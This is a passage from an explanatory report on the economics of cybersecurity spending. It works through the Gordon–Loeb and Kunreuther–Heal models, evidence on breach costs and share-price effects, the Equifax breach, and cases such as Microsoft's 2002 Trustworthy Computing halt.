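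According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the result to a large range of formulas. But it does not hold for every formula. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers a threat that a firm can eliminate for a fixed sum. As spending approaches that sum, each dollar removes a growing share of the remaining threat. He shows that the best spending can then approach 50 per cent of the expected loss, and that a slightly altered formula gives the same limit while meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If he relaxes one technical condition about smoothness, the best spending can approach 100 per cent. For example, a firm that can steadily reduce a $100 expected loss to zero by spending $95 should spend the full $95.

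Large fixed costs can also push optimal spending above the ceiling, as Gordon and Loeb acknowledge. They assume that the firm already has basic protection and can add to it a little at a time.

The 37 per cent figure is an upper limit, though managers sometimes treat it as a target. In a hypothetical example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an appliance maker spends $4 million to protect a database with an expected loss of $60 million, which is less than 7 per cent of that loss. The right figure depends on how much protection each dollar buys, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume either family of formulas describes a real system. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, so their model was not meant for pipelines or federal personnel records.

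### Adding the losses of other people

Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues later extended the model to include losses to others in L, which makes it more useful for judging underinvestment. If the breach in the worked example would also cost customers and other firms $3 million, the formula stays the same but L becomes $4 million.

| | Firm counts only its own loss | Firm counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
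| Loss from a breach | $1 million | $4 million |
| Best spending | $145,000 | $390,000 |
| Risk of a breach | 24% | 12% |
| Cost to the firm: spending plus its expected loss | $390,000 | $512,000 |
| Expected loss to others | $735,000 | $367,000 |
| Total cost to society | $1,125,000 | $880,000 |

The firm in the first column invests the amount that is best for itself, which is $245,000 less than the amount that is best for society. Moving to the second column would cost the firm $122,000 and save other people three times as much, but those people have not offered to cover the firm's cost.

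With these values of v and α, extra protection is not worth buying for a firm whose own loss would be less than about $167,000, so the firm may do nothing even if other people would lose millions.

Even the socially best level of security spending grows more slowly than the losses from attacks. Between the two columns, the loss quadruples but spending rises only 2.7 times, because each further cut in risk costs more than the last. Security budgets that grow more slowly than the damage from attacks are therefore weak evidence of neglect.

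Interviews suggest that real firms behave like the one in the first column. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a study for the Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed senior executives and found that they gave little, if any, thought to externalities when deciding what to spend. Interview answers can be unreliable, but the executives had no obvious reason to invent this one.

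### When one firm's protection depends on another's

The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model controls its own risk. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study organisations that can be harmed by one another's security failures. Their main example is an airline that can screen bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in December 1988 was in a bag that had started its journey on another plane in Malta. Computers on a shared network have a similar problem, because an intruder who gets into one can often reach the rest.

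In Kunreuther and Heal's example, two identical firms can each pay c = $185 for protection, which removes a firm's own risk of a direct breach (p = 0.2). An unprotected firm infects the other with probability q = 0.1, whether or not the other has bought protection. A breach costs L = $1,000, and a second breach does no further damage. The table gives one firm's expected cost.

| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
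|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | $185 | $285 |
| Firm does not | $200 | $280 |

Protecting itself saves the firm $15 if its partner does the same, but leaves it $5 worse off if its partner does not. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing course alone: either both firms protect themselves or neither does. Each firm is $95 better off when both do than when neither does.

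A bad partner weakens the case for protection because some of the money is wasted. In one case out of ten the partner would have infected the firm anyway, so stopping a direct breach is worth only pL(1 − q), or $180, instead of pL, or $200. What happens depends on where the cost of protection falls:

| Cost of protection | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below $180 | Both firms protect themselves |
| $180 to $200 | Either both do or neither does |
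| $200 to $280 | Neither does, though both would gain if both did |
| Above $280 | Neither does, and protection is not worth its cost |

When protection costs between $180 and $200, each firm will buy it if confident that the other will too, and an industry association might be able to provide that confidence. A small fine would also work. If protection costs $185, fining one unprotected firm a little over $5 would make it buy protection, and the other would then choose to do the same. When protection costs between $200 and $280, that confidence doesn't help, because a firm whose partner is protected does better by staying unprotected. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires binding agreements, rules or larger payments.

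A firm has less reason to buy protection as the number of unprotected computers on its network grows. The most it would pay falls from $180 with one unprotected neighbour to about $77 with nine and about $1 with 49. The figure for airlines hardly changes, because a bomb can destroy only one plane while a virus can infect every machine on a network.

In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Tyler Moore describe Kunreuther and Heal's result rather differently, writing that one party's protection may discourage others from investing because they can enjoy its benefits for free. That is true of vaccination, where a person surrounded by vaccinated people has less to fear. In Kunreuther and Heal's computer example, however, each firm has more reason to protect itself when others have done so. The distinction matters for policy because early adopters would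 encourage others to follow in a computer network but might discourage them in a vaccination campaign.

Some security technology also does little for an organisation until many others use it. This is why more secure versions of the internet's systems for looking up addresses and routing traffic spread slowly. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, spread faster because a company could install it on its own machines and benefit at once.

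The economist Hal Varian added that the result depends on how individual efforts combine. Testing for flaws depends on the testers' total effort, so adding testers makes a program safer, but writing code without flaws can depend on the most careless programmer, in which case adding programmers makes it less safe. Anderson and Moore infer that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

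### When the people in charge do not bear the loss

Externalities are one form of misaligned incentives, a broader problem in which the party best placed to prevent a failure is not the one that suffers from it. Anderson and Moore's main example is card fraud. When an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore suggest that bank staff became lazy and careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

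This comparison covers only two countries, which differed in other ways, and Anderson and Moore give no fraud figures. If they are right, bad incentives made the British banks' spending less effective but did not reduce it. Later accounts have tended to leave this out. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, a guide written for Britain's NCSC, writes that the rules weakened British banks' incentive to invest in technology against fraud, but does not mention that they spent more on security overall.

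Industrial control systems, which run power stations and pipelines, are a clearer case of spending too little. Their designers did not expect them to be connected to the internet, so they gave them few defences. Operators have connected thousands of them anyway, because remote access is cheaper than sending an engineer. Publicly known attacks have been rare, and customers bear most of the loss in a long power cut. Moore, in *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), concludes that utilities will underinvest in protection against these wider losses.

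A utility that makes this choice is spending the right amount by its own standard. A firm spends too little by that standard only if someone inside it has the wrong incentives or the wrong information. Gordon and Loeb note that their model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the chief information security officer. A manager who earns a bonus for cutting costs this year and expects to leave before any breach may spend less than the owners want.

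### The race to market and buyers who cannot judge

Software vendors have their own reasons to neglect security. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing, so vendors profit greatly from selling more copies. Many programs also become more useful as more people adopt them. Together these features tend to let one or two companies dominate a market, which makes it vital to enter first. Anderson and Moore call the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

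A company building an operating system must attract other companies to write programs for it, and strict security makes those programs harder to write. So vendors tend to leave security until they dominate the market. Microsoft followed this pattern with Windows, according to Moore. Windows XP had many serious security flaws, and the company invested heavily in security only for the next version, Vista, by which time it already dominated the market. Vista was late and over budget, partly because security is hard to add to a finished design.

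Customers could prevent this by refusing to buy insecure products, but only if they could recognise them. Anderson compared the software market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". A town might have 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers would therefore offer $1,500, the average value. But no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market and the price drops to about $1,000. Good cars go unsold even though buyers would happily pay for cars they knew were good.

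A software buyer can compare prices and features but has little way to check a claim that a product is secure. Vendors therefore put their effort into what buyers can see. Anderson and Moore add that the vendor often does not know how secure its product is either, which makes the software market worse than the used-car market. Around 1990, vendors told the National Research Council that customers asked for security but would not pay for it, which fits the theory.

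A trustworthy inspection would solve the problem in the car example, but certificates can be unreliable. A study by Benjamin Edelman, which Anderson and Moore cite, found that about 3 per cent of websites were malicious, compared with 8 per cent of those certified by one large provider. Dishonest sites had more to gain from certification, and the provider evidently did not check them carefully enough.

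In December 2025 Japan's government announced a plan for a more demanding scheme, which would rate companies' security from three to five stars so that large buyers can check their suppliers. Three stars require a company's declaration, confirmed by a security expert, and four require certification by an outside body. Kanai and Matsuura (2026) extend the Gordon–Loeb model to this scheme in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*. In their simulations, companies seek three stars to avoid losing customers and go further only if more stars would win them extra business. Generous subsidies for the lowest rating can then backfire, because companies stop at three stars. The results depend on values Kanai and Matsuura chose for the simulations, so they don't establish how large this risk is in practice.

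Moore argues that when information is this poor, society is probably buying the wrong mix of defences. Frightened customers may pay for useless products, and security companies have an incentive to exaggerate the threat. The market for lemons explains why software quality is too low, but it is a poor guide to whether customers spend too little on security.

### When firms spend too much

Protection can also hurt others by diverting attacks to them. Suppose a thief plans to pick one of two equally exposed firms at random and steal $1,000, so each firm has an expected loss of $500. If one firm spends $300 on better defences, the thief goes to the other, which now expects to lose the full $1,000 and has good reason to spend $300 as well. Once both have done so, the thief chooses at random again. The firms have spent $600 between them without preventing the theft, and each firm's expected cost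 has risen to $800.

Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, models how untargeted and targeted attacks affect security spending. In the model, firms spend too little on protection against viruses and worms, which strike wherever they can, because one firm's protection also helps others. They spend too much on protection against attackers who choose their victims, because it diverts attacks to other firms. Using Korean surveys from 2007 and 2008, Shim found that firms suffering targeted attacks invested less in security than firms suffering untargeted ones. This finding does not directly test the model, though it appears to contradict it, because the model compares each firm's spending with what would be best for society, which the surveys could not measure.

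Diversion also requires that attackers can see who has better defences. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, describe the reverse case of Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. Owners without the device benefited too. A security measure may either divert attacks to others or help protect them, depending on what an attacker learns before committing to a target, so one firm's defences can create both negative and positive externalities.

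In *Is There a Market Failure In Cybersecurity?*, Eli Dourado and Jerry Brito of the Mercatus Center accept that insecurity harms others but deny that this alone justifies regulation. A homeowner's garden pleases everyone who walks past, yet most people plant gardens without a subsidy because they enjoy them enough themselves. Similarly, if companies' own potential losses are large enough to make them protect themselves, the benefits to others will not change what they do.

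Dourado and Brito's argument works when a firm either buys protection or doesn't. When protection costs less than $180 in Kunreuther and Heal's example, both firms buy it and a subsidy would achieve nothing. The argument works less well when a firm can always buy a little more. In the extended Gordon–Loeb example, the firm has plenty at stake but spends only $145,000, when the best amount is $390,000. Dourado and Brito's evidence that companies were devoting a growing share of their IT budgets to security shows that companies take their own risks seriously. But a firm that raised its spending from $100,000 to $145,000 would fit this evidence and still spend too little.

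Economic models of security spending also draw on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can bargain their way to the best outcome if it is clear who has which rights and negotiation is easy. A writer and a violinist who are neighbours can agree on who pays for soundproofing. Similarly, a large company and its software supplier can write security into a contract. But Moore describes a network of hijacked computers, Reactor Mailer, that used at least 220,000 machines a day to send junk email. The recipients could not have negotiated with all the owners, most of whom presumably did not know their machines were involved.

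The case for market failure is strongest where there are many victims and they have no contract with the careless organisation, and weaker between businesses that deal with each other directly.

### What a salient incident changes

In the Gordon–Loeb model, news of an attack affects a firm's spending only by changing its beliefs about v and L. Suppose the firm in the worked example thinks v is 0.3 and so spends about $73,000. If a breach at a competitor persuades it that v is really 0.6, it will roughly double its spending, to $145,000. It will then have corrected its mistake and will no longer be underinvesting by its own standard.

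The other $3 million of the loss still falls on other people, so the firm has no reason to raise its spending to $390,000. Fear could make it spend that much only if it believed a breach would cost it $4 million, four times the real amount. Its spending would then drop back when it learned the truth. A widely reported attack could therefore lead other firms to spend less if it turns out to have cost its victim little.

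Discovering a weakness can also reduce spending. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, with a potential loss L of $400,000, a firm that believes its vulnerability v is 0.5 should spend about $47,000. If it learns that v is 0.8, it should spend nothing, because the information has become too expensive to protect. This result depends heavily on the formula, but managers do sometimes respond to bad news about an old system by giving up on it.

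Small changes in belief can have much larger effects when firms depend on one another. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, protection costs $185 and two unprotected firms have no reason to act. If an incident raises their estimate of the chance of a direct breach from 20 to 21 per cent, protection is worth $189 even beside an unprotected partner, and both will buy it. An incident could also lead both to buy protection without changing any estimate of risk, if each expected the other to respond. But an equally publicised supply-chain compromise might discourage protection. If it raises the estimated chance of a breach through an unprotected partner from 10 to 30 per cent, while the direct risk stays at 20 per cent, protection beside such a partner is worth only $140.

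Software buyers learn from an incident that one product had weak security, usually after they have bought it. They still cannot tell whether a rival product is more secure, and a new vendor still gains by reaching the market first.

Changes in who pays for a breach usually come from laws and contracts, but publicity alone can shift some of the loss to the firm. If customers leave firms that expose their data, the firm in the worked example bears part of the $3 million itself. If half of it shifted, the firm would spend about $287,000 on security. Customers can leave only if they hear about the breach and have somewhere else to go. In 2017 the credit bureau Equifax exposed the records of 143 million people, most of whom had never chosen to do business with it and so could not respond by leaving.

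## Company data on what breaches cost and how firms respond

To decide how much to spend on security, a firm needs some idea of what a breach would cost it. Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, studied the cost of 12,000 incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that supplies loss data to insurers. They included thefts of personal data, attacks that disrupted services or stole trade secrets, phishing, and companies' own misuse of customer data. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) puts the typical cost of a breach at about $200,000, roughly equal to a typical company's annual security budget. Most incidents cost the company less than 0.4 per cent of its yearly revenue.

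Romanosky compared that 0.4 per cent with the 5 per cent of revenue that businesses are thought to lose to fraud each year. eWEEK's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* adds 1.3 per cent for theft and other stock losses in shops. These comparisons set the cost of one incident against a yearly total, but most firms do not have a recorded incident every year, so a stricter comparison would make the typical cyber loss look even smaller.

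Romanosky's figures cover investigation, notifying customers, credit monitoring and legal action, but not damage to reputation, falls in share price or harm to other people. He also had costs for only 921 incidents, about 8 per cent of the total, according to CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020). Advisen takes its costs from published estimates, court records and freedom of information requests. Incidents that led to lawsuits are therefore more likely to have known costs than those that firms quickly fixed themselves. This probably makes the typical figure too high.

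CISA set Romanosky's results beside those from other collections of incidents. NetDiligence's figures come from insurance claims.

| Data | Incidents with a known cost | Median cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, 2005–2015 (Romanosky) | 921 | $250,000 | $7.8 million |
| Advisen, 2009–2019 | 1,900 | $196,000 | $19.1 million |
| Risk Based Security, US incidents | 252 | $609,000 | $14.3 million |
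| NetDiligence, firms with revenue under $2 billion, 2014–2018 | 2,003 | $48,000 | $178,000 |
| NetDiligence, larger firms, 2014–2018 | 78 | $1.0 million | $5.6 million |

The average costs are 4 to 97 times the medians because a few very costly incidents account for most of the total. In Risk Based Security's data on 62 public bodies, dropping the three costliest incidents cuts the average from $2.6 million to about $560,000.

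CISA prefers the median for this reason, and an average that depends on three cases is certainly unreliable. But a firm deciding what to spend needs the average, because rare disasters are part of what it is trying to avoid. If a firm has a 5 per cent chance of an incident each year, its expected annual loss is $12,500 using Romanosky's median and $392,000 using his average. A $200,000 security budget that looks extravagant by the median therefore looks quite modest by the average.

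NetDiligence's figures come from insurance claims, so they miss small incidents and parts of large ones. Policies exclude some losses and cap others, and insurers may never hear about an incident that costs less than the amount the client has agreed to pay itself, which can reach $15 million or more for large companies.

Romanosky's figure of 0.4 per cent of revenue is out of date, because the data end in 2015, before ransomware became common among large companies. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), which draws on the same supplier's records, finds that the cost of incidents relative to revenue has risen eightfold and that extreme losses have risen fivefold, to $32 million. The trend varies by industry. Median losses at professional services firms rose 25-fold over 15 years, while losses at retailers fell sharply. The dollar figures also depend on how researchers draw the sample. Cyentia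 Institute's *IRIS 2022* (2022) put the top 5 per cent of losses at $52 million or more, above the $32 million in the later report.

### What share prices can and cannot measure

When a listed company has not published the cost of a breach, researchers can use its share price to estimate the loss. In an event study, they estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market, then subtract that expected movement from the actual movement when the attack became public. For example, if a share normally moves 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market, and the market rises by 0.5 per cent on the day of the news, the share should rise by 0.6 per cent. If it falls by 2 per cent instead, its "abnormal return" is −2.6 per cent. Averaging over many attacks cancels out much of the effect of unrelated news about each company.

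*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known recent study. It covers 307 attacks on 224 American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders took personal information. The researchers checked the announcement dates by hand and were able to test the share price response in 165 cases. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.8 per cent. It was −1.1 per cent when the attackers took financial information such as card numbers, and too small to distinguish from zero when they did not.

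Kamiya and colleagues also found that shareholders lost $104 billion in 75 attacks, while the companies' known costs for investigation, repairs and penalties came to just over $1 billion. They attribute the difference largely to lost reputation, but their comparison exaggerates it. They selected the 75 attacks because the share price had fallen, and many shares fall by chance over any three days. They also had cost information for only 21 of the attacks, so the total counts the other 54 as having cost nothing. Within those 21, known costs still account for less than 7 per cent of the fall, so the gap is probably real but smaller than these totals suggest.

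Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, question whether cyber incidents have a general effect on share prices. They found an average abnormal return of −0.89 per cent for incidents from 2012 to 2022, close to the earlier result and equal to $277 billion of market value. The average was highly significant by the usual tests. But share prices become more volatile around such news, and attacks often hit similar companies whose shares move together, so the incidents are not fully independent evidence. After correcting for both problems, they could no longer distinguish the average from zero. Data breaches still stood out, at −1.3 per cent, as did incidents at healthcare companies, at −5.2 per cent. The corrected result does not prove that the average effect is zero, but the estimate is too uncertain to base a security budget on.

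*Dangerous Games* (Fedele and Roner, 2020), a review of research on security investment, notes that event studies can include only attacks that become public, and that companies tend to keep quiet about the others. It cites a 2018 study by Eli Amir and colleagues, which compared attacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7 per cent for disclosed attacks and 3.6 per cent for withheld ones. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack. But if managers hide the worst cases, studies of disclosed attacks understate the damage.

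Even a perfect event study would miss losses that customers bear, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect. When a thief borrows money in a customer's name, the customer may spend months sorting it out, but the company's profits fall only if the customer leaves or sues, or a regulator imposes a fine.

### Equifax as a worked example

In March 2017 the security staff of the credit bureau Equifax told colleagues to patch a newly announced flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. Nobody patched the site where people dispute errors in their credit records. Intruders got in through that site in May, and Equifax didn't notice them until late July. Equifax announced the breach on 7 September and later raised its count of people affected from 143 million to about 147 million.

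Equifax's shares closed at about $143 that day and at about $93 eight days later, a fall of 35 per cent that took roughly $6 billion off the company's value. The price took about two years to recover. By then the American market had risen by about a fifth, so shareholders were still worse off than if they had owned an average company. An event study with a three-day window would have measured only part of the fall and none of the recovery.

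In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle cases brought by federal and state authorities, or between $4 and $5 for each person affected. It is hard to say whether that was too little, because it is unclear how much those people lost. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with stealing the data. Spies have less reason than ordinary criminals to use stolen records for fraud, so the victims' direct losses may have been small, although few of them would have agreed to the risk.

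Equifax earns most of its money from banks and other companies, and its revenue rose slightly, from $3.36 billion in 2017 to $3.41 billion in 2018. It lost money mainly on lawyers, settlements and new technology. Cybersecurity Dive lists Equifax as one of five companies that lost more than $1 billion, out of the 103 with the largest incidents since 2015.

Equifax then spent heavily, planning an extra $1.25 billion on technology and security from 2018 to 2020, or more than $400 million a year. A settlement with consumers required it to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, or $200 million a year. Equifax had therefore already planned to spend faster than the settlement required. Both sums include general improvements, such as moving systems to the cloud, so neither measures security spending alone.

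A larger budget in 2016 probably would not have prevented the Equifax breach. The patch was free and staff had been told to install it, but the company had no reliable way of checking that someone had.

### What companies change after an attack

Equifax was an extreme case, and most victims change much less. The most direct evidence on hiring is *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, in which Sarah Bana, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched breaches to job advertisements. After a breach, a company's chance of advertising a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points. The advertisements implied, on average, about $62,000 a year in extra wages for security, legal and public relations staff combined. Companies often looked for public relations staff first.

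This response is small, but the typical loss is small too. A company that has just lost $200,000 and has no reason to think its risk has changed would be foolish to hire a large team. Counting job advertisements also leaves out consultants, software and staff who move from other departments, so the study understates the total response.

Mutallimov, Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched listed American companies hit by 338 attacks between 2014 and 2025 with similar companies in the same industries that had not been attacked, then compared how the two groups' accounts changed (a difference-in-differences method). Overheads at the attacked companies rose relative to the others, with the increase peaking at about 7 per cent two quarters after the attack became public. For a company with overheads of $500 million a quarter,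 that is an extra $35 million. Four quarters after disclosure, the estimate was still nearly 6 per cent but statistically weak, and the study did not track companies beyond that point.

Overheads include lawyers, advertising and executives' salaries as well as security staff, and the accounts do not separate them. The 7 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how much security raised overheads, and the true figure could be far lower. Property and equipment also rose, by about 4 per cent, though the increase was statistically clear in only one quarter.

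The response depended on the type of attack. Companies that lost data invested in equipment and research, and their debt and other obligations were nearly 13 per cent higher after three quarters. Ransomware victims lost earnings but showed no comparable rise in investment. This is odd if firms respond mainly to their own losses, because ransomware hurts the victim directly while a data breach mostly exposes other people. Lawsuits and regulatory action may explain the difference, since both tend to follow the loss of personal data. Alternatively, a company whose factories have stood idle after a ransomware attack may have less money to invest.

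Mutallimov and colleagues had to leave out 116 attacks because they had too few quarterly accounts from before or after them. Any company that collapsed or was sold soon after an attack would be missing, so the study probably understates the worst outcomes. They also tested many items in the accounts, so a few of the significant results may be due to chance.

Investors would struggle to learn from a company's filings whether it raised its security budget after an attack. Adams and Moore (2025), in *Empirical analysis of firms targeted by ransomware*, extracted 7,681 statements about cybersecurity from the filings of 61 ransomware victims and found them scattered through long legal documents.

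Boards pay more attention to risk after a breach, and the change lasts, at least formally. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies for three years before and after the attack. The attacked companies became 19 percentage points more likely to have their boards explicitly monitor risk, and the difference grew to 29 points by the third year. Chief executives' bonuses shrank as a share of their pay, and companies replaced some share options, which reward risk-taking, with restricted stock.

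Firms can give security more attention without protecting themselves better, however. An earlier version of the same study, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), found that investment of all kinds fell in the short run, whereas Mutallimov and colleagues found that investment in equipment rose. The two studies cover different years and use different measures, so both may be right. Security spending could also have risen while companies cut other spending.

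Some of the money that companies spend after a breach does not go toward keeping attackers out. In *Hacking corporate reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026) use data breaches to study how companies repair their standing with customers, employees and others, which a company can do without improving its security.

Local governments are a useful comparison because their investors care about repayment, not profits. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jensen and Paine of ransomware attacks on American municipalities. IT spending rose over the 24 months after an attack, and interest rates on the municipalities' bonds gradually fell. Jensen and Paine attribute the lower rates to reduced cyber risk. If they are right, investors rewarded the extra spending. But IT spending again covers more than security, and some of the increase may have gone to replacing damaged computers.

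There is less evidence on competitors. Kamiya and colleagues found that shares of other companies in the same industry fell by about 0.4 per cent over three days, so investors seem to treat an attack as bad news for the whole industry rather than as a chance for rivals to win customers. Competitors' managers might agree and spend more, but share prices cannot show whether they did.

The timing of the spending may also matter. *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. The benefit was greater when the early investment was voluntary than when a regulator required it. Organisations that plan ahead are probably better run in other ways too, which would make early spending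 look more effective than it is.

Firms also raise cybersecurity budgets for reasons other than breaches. In a 2018 survey, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues found that firms invested more when they regarded cybersecurity as an important part of their controls over financial reporting. American law requires executives to personally certify those controls, so firms have this reason to invest every year, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

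### Is low spending rational?

If a typical breach costs $200,000 and customers mostly stay, a company that spends little on security may be doing what its owners would want. Like Gordon and Loeb's model, Romanosky's argument in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?* (2019) allows for some breaches even when firms spend the right amount. He adds that having no breaches at all would suggest that firms were spending too much. Researchers have made little effort to test whether firms already spend the right amount, so he thinks they have little reason to reject the idea.

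He also doubts that customers lose much. By his rough calculation, the number of Americans who suffered identity fraud in 2017 was about 9 per cent of the number of records exposed that year, and many victims lost no money. People who received breach notices seemed fairly satisfied with how companies had responded. If customers do lose little, the usual fallback argument, that firms spend enough on security for their own interests but too little for society's, also needs evidence.

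Some evidence suggests that managers understand their companies' cyber risks. In *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023) measured how much companies discussed cyber risk in calls with investors, using data from more than 13,000 firms in 85 countries. Companies that scored as more exposed were more likely to be attacked later. This fits Romanosky's view that firms know about the danger and have decided how much of it to accept.

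Rare disasters are the main difficulty for the argument. According to Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2020* (2020), a typical loss is about $200,000, but one loss in ten exceeds $20 million. Those large losses alone add at least $2 million to the average cost of an incident. A firm that planned only for the typical loss would ignore at least nine-tenths of its expected loss and so spend too little by its own standard. It is unclear whether firms plan this way. Large companies buy insurance and hire people to think about extreme losses, but a manager who has seen only small incidents may reasonably doubt that a large one is coming.

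The largest losses can also exceed what a company can pay. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), the study of 103 incidents behind Cybersecurity Dive's list, includes losses of nearly 100 times the victim's yearly revenue. The owners of a limited company can lose only what they have put into it, and the rest falls on lenders, suppliers and customers. Small firms are most exposed because losses rise more slowly than firm size, as *The drivers of cyber risk* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found in a database of over 100,000 events. In Cyentia's 2022 data, small firms were the victims in 89 per cent of the incidents that cost more than a tenth of revenue. Ignoring the risk of a ruinous attack can be rational for such a firm, since bankruptcy would cost its owners the same whether the damage was $1 million or $50 million.

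Firms have little reason to publicise a minor infection, so the typical incident probably costs less than the databases suggest, which supports Romanosky's argument. But the databases also miss thefts of designs and negotiating positions, as well as secret ransom payments, and these could be very expensive. CISA found no defensible way to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Only 27 of the 103 extreme incidents appeared in filings to the American securities regulator, although some of the victims may not have had to file.

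Romanosky's evidence on customers concerns personal data and is of little use for understanding attacks that stop services. When NotPetya disabled the systems of the drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx, it also harmed people waiting for medicines and parcels. No reliable total exists for such losses. The national estimates that CISA reviewed mostly range from under $1 billion to $242 billion a year, and CISA concluded that they were too inconsistent to use as a baseline for deciding what security is worth.

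Romanosky examined how insurers, who pay many of the bills for breaches, set their premiums. He found that the price depended largely on a client's size, its industry and the amount of cover, and sometimes not at all on its security. The insurers did not know which precautions prevented losses. Most of their clients presumably did not know either, so it is hard to call any particular security budget, large or small, the result of a rational calculation.

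## Comparisons of incidents that changed practice with those that did not

Averages over hundreds of attacks hide the few occasions when people changed how they built or ran computer systems. Comparing those occasions with famous attacks that changed little is a rough natural experiment. No researcher controlled how the cases differed, and many of the differences may be unrelated to the outcome, so the comparison can suggest explanations but cannot prove them.

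### The purchasing rule of 1987

The federal "C2 by '92" rule came more than fifteen months before the Morris worm, so it was not a response to it. The *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, the government committee responsible for such policies, required shared systems holding classified or sensitive information to meet level C2 of the Orange Book by 1992. At that level, owners control who can open their files and the system records who did what. The policy applied to computers operated by federal agencies and their contractors, and only encouraged private companies to follow it.

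The rule followed years of preparation. Intelligence agencies had been testing computers since the late 1960s by trying to break into them, and their teams always succeeded. In 1978 a group of computer scientists proposed that the government evaluate products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how federal strategy moved from funding research to evaluating commercial products.

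The ratings fit the common belief that the rule increased the supply of C2 products. According to the National Academies chapter, the government had rated 20 systems by late October 1990, with 13 at C2, six above it and one below. Some vendors might have aimed for C2 anyway, because higher levels demand more work. Nobody measured whether the rated systems suffered fewer break-ins.

Few vendors had reason to exceed the level buyers required. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announces a C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0, which had been on sale for more than three years. It describes C2 as the highest rating a general-purpose operating system can achieve, but Multics had earned B2, two levels higher, in 1985.

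### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Two worms, Code Red in July 2001 and Nimda in September, spread through Microsoft's web server software. About a month before Code Red appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. After Nimda, Gartner advised companies infected by both worms to start looking for another web server. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees in a memo that trustworthy computing was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. Gates wrote that if a new feature conflicted with security, "we need to choose security".

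Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) credits Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU with prompting the Trustworthy Computing memo. Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* (September 2002) gives a more complicated account from Lipner, the company's director of security assurance. Microsoft had set up a team to remove vulnerabilities from its products in early 2000. In November and December 2001, the one to two thousand developers of part of its new .NET software stopped all other work until they were satisfied with its security. Lipner's colleagues drew up a similar plan for Windows in December and got senior managers to approve it, so the memo publicised a halt that Microsoft had already planned.

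In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 others in ten sessions. In February and March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. They listed how an attacker might threaten each component (threat modelling), reviewed the code and tried to break it. A named developer had to sign off every file. They also switched off features that most customers did not need, so that a flaw in one of them would expose fewer machines. If all 8,500 people worked full time on this, it took about 1,400 person-years. Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, told Network World that security problems delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months.

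The worms seem to have made an existing effort much larger. Lipner said that Microsoft first responded to them with tools for customers, then began asking how to "get ahead of this", which largely led to the company-wide programme. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) describes the programme as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and judges it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's leadership. Microsoft also had commercial reasons. Gates wanted customers to trust its planned web services, and a company that already dominated its market could better withstand a delay.

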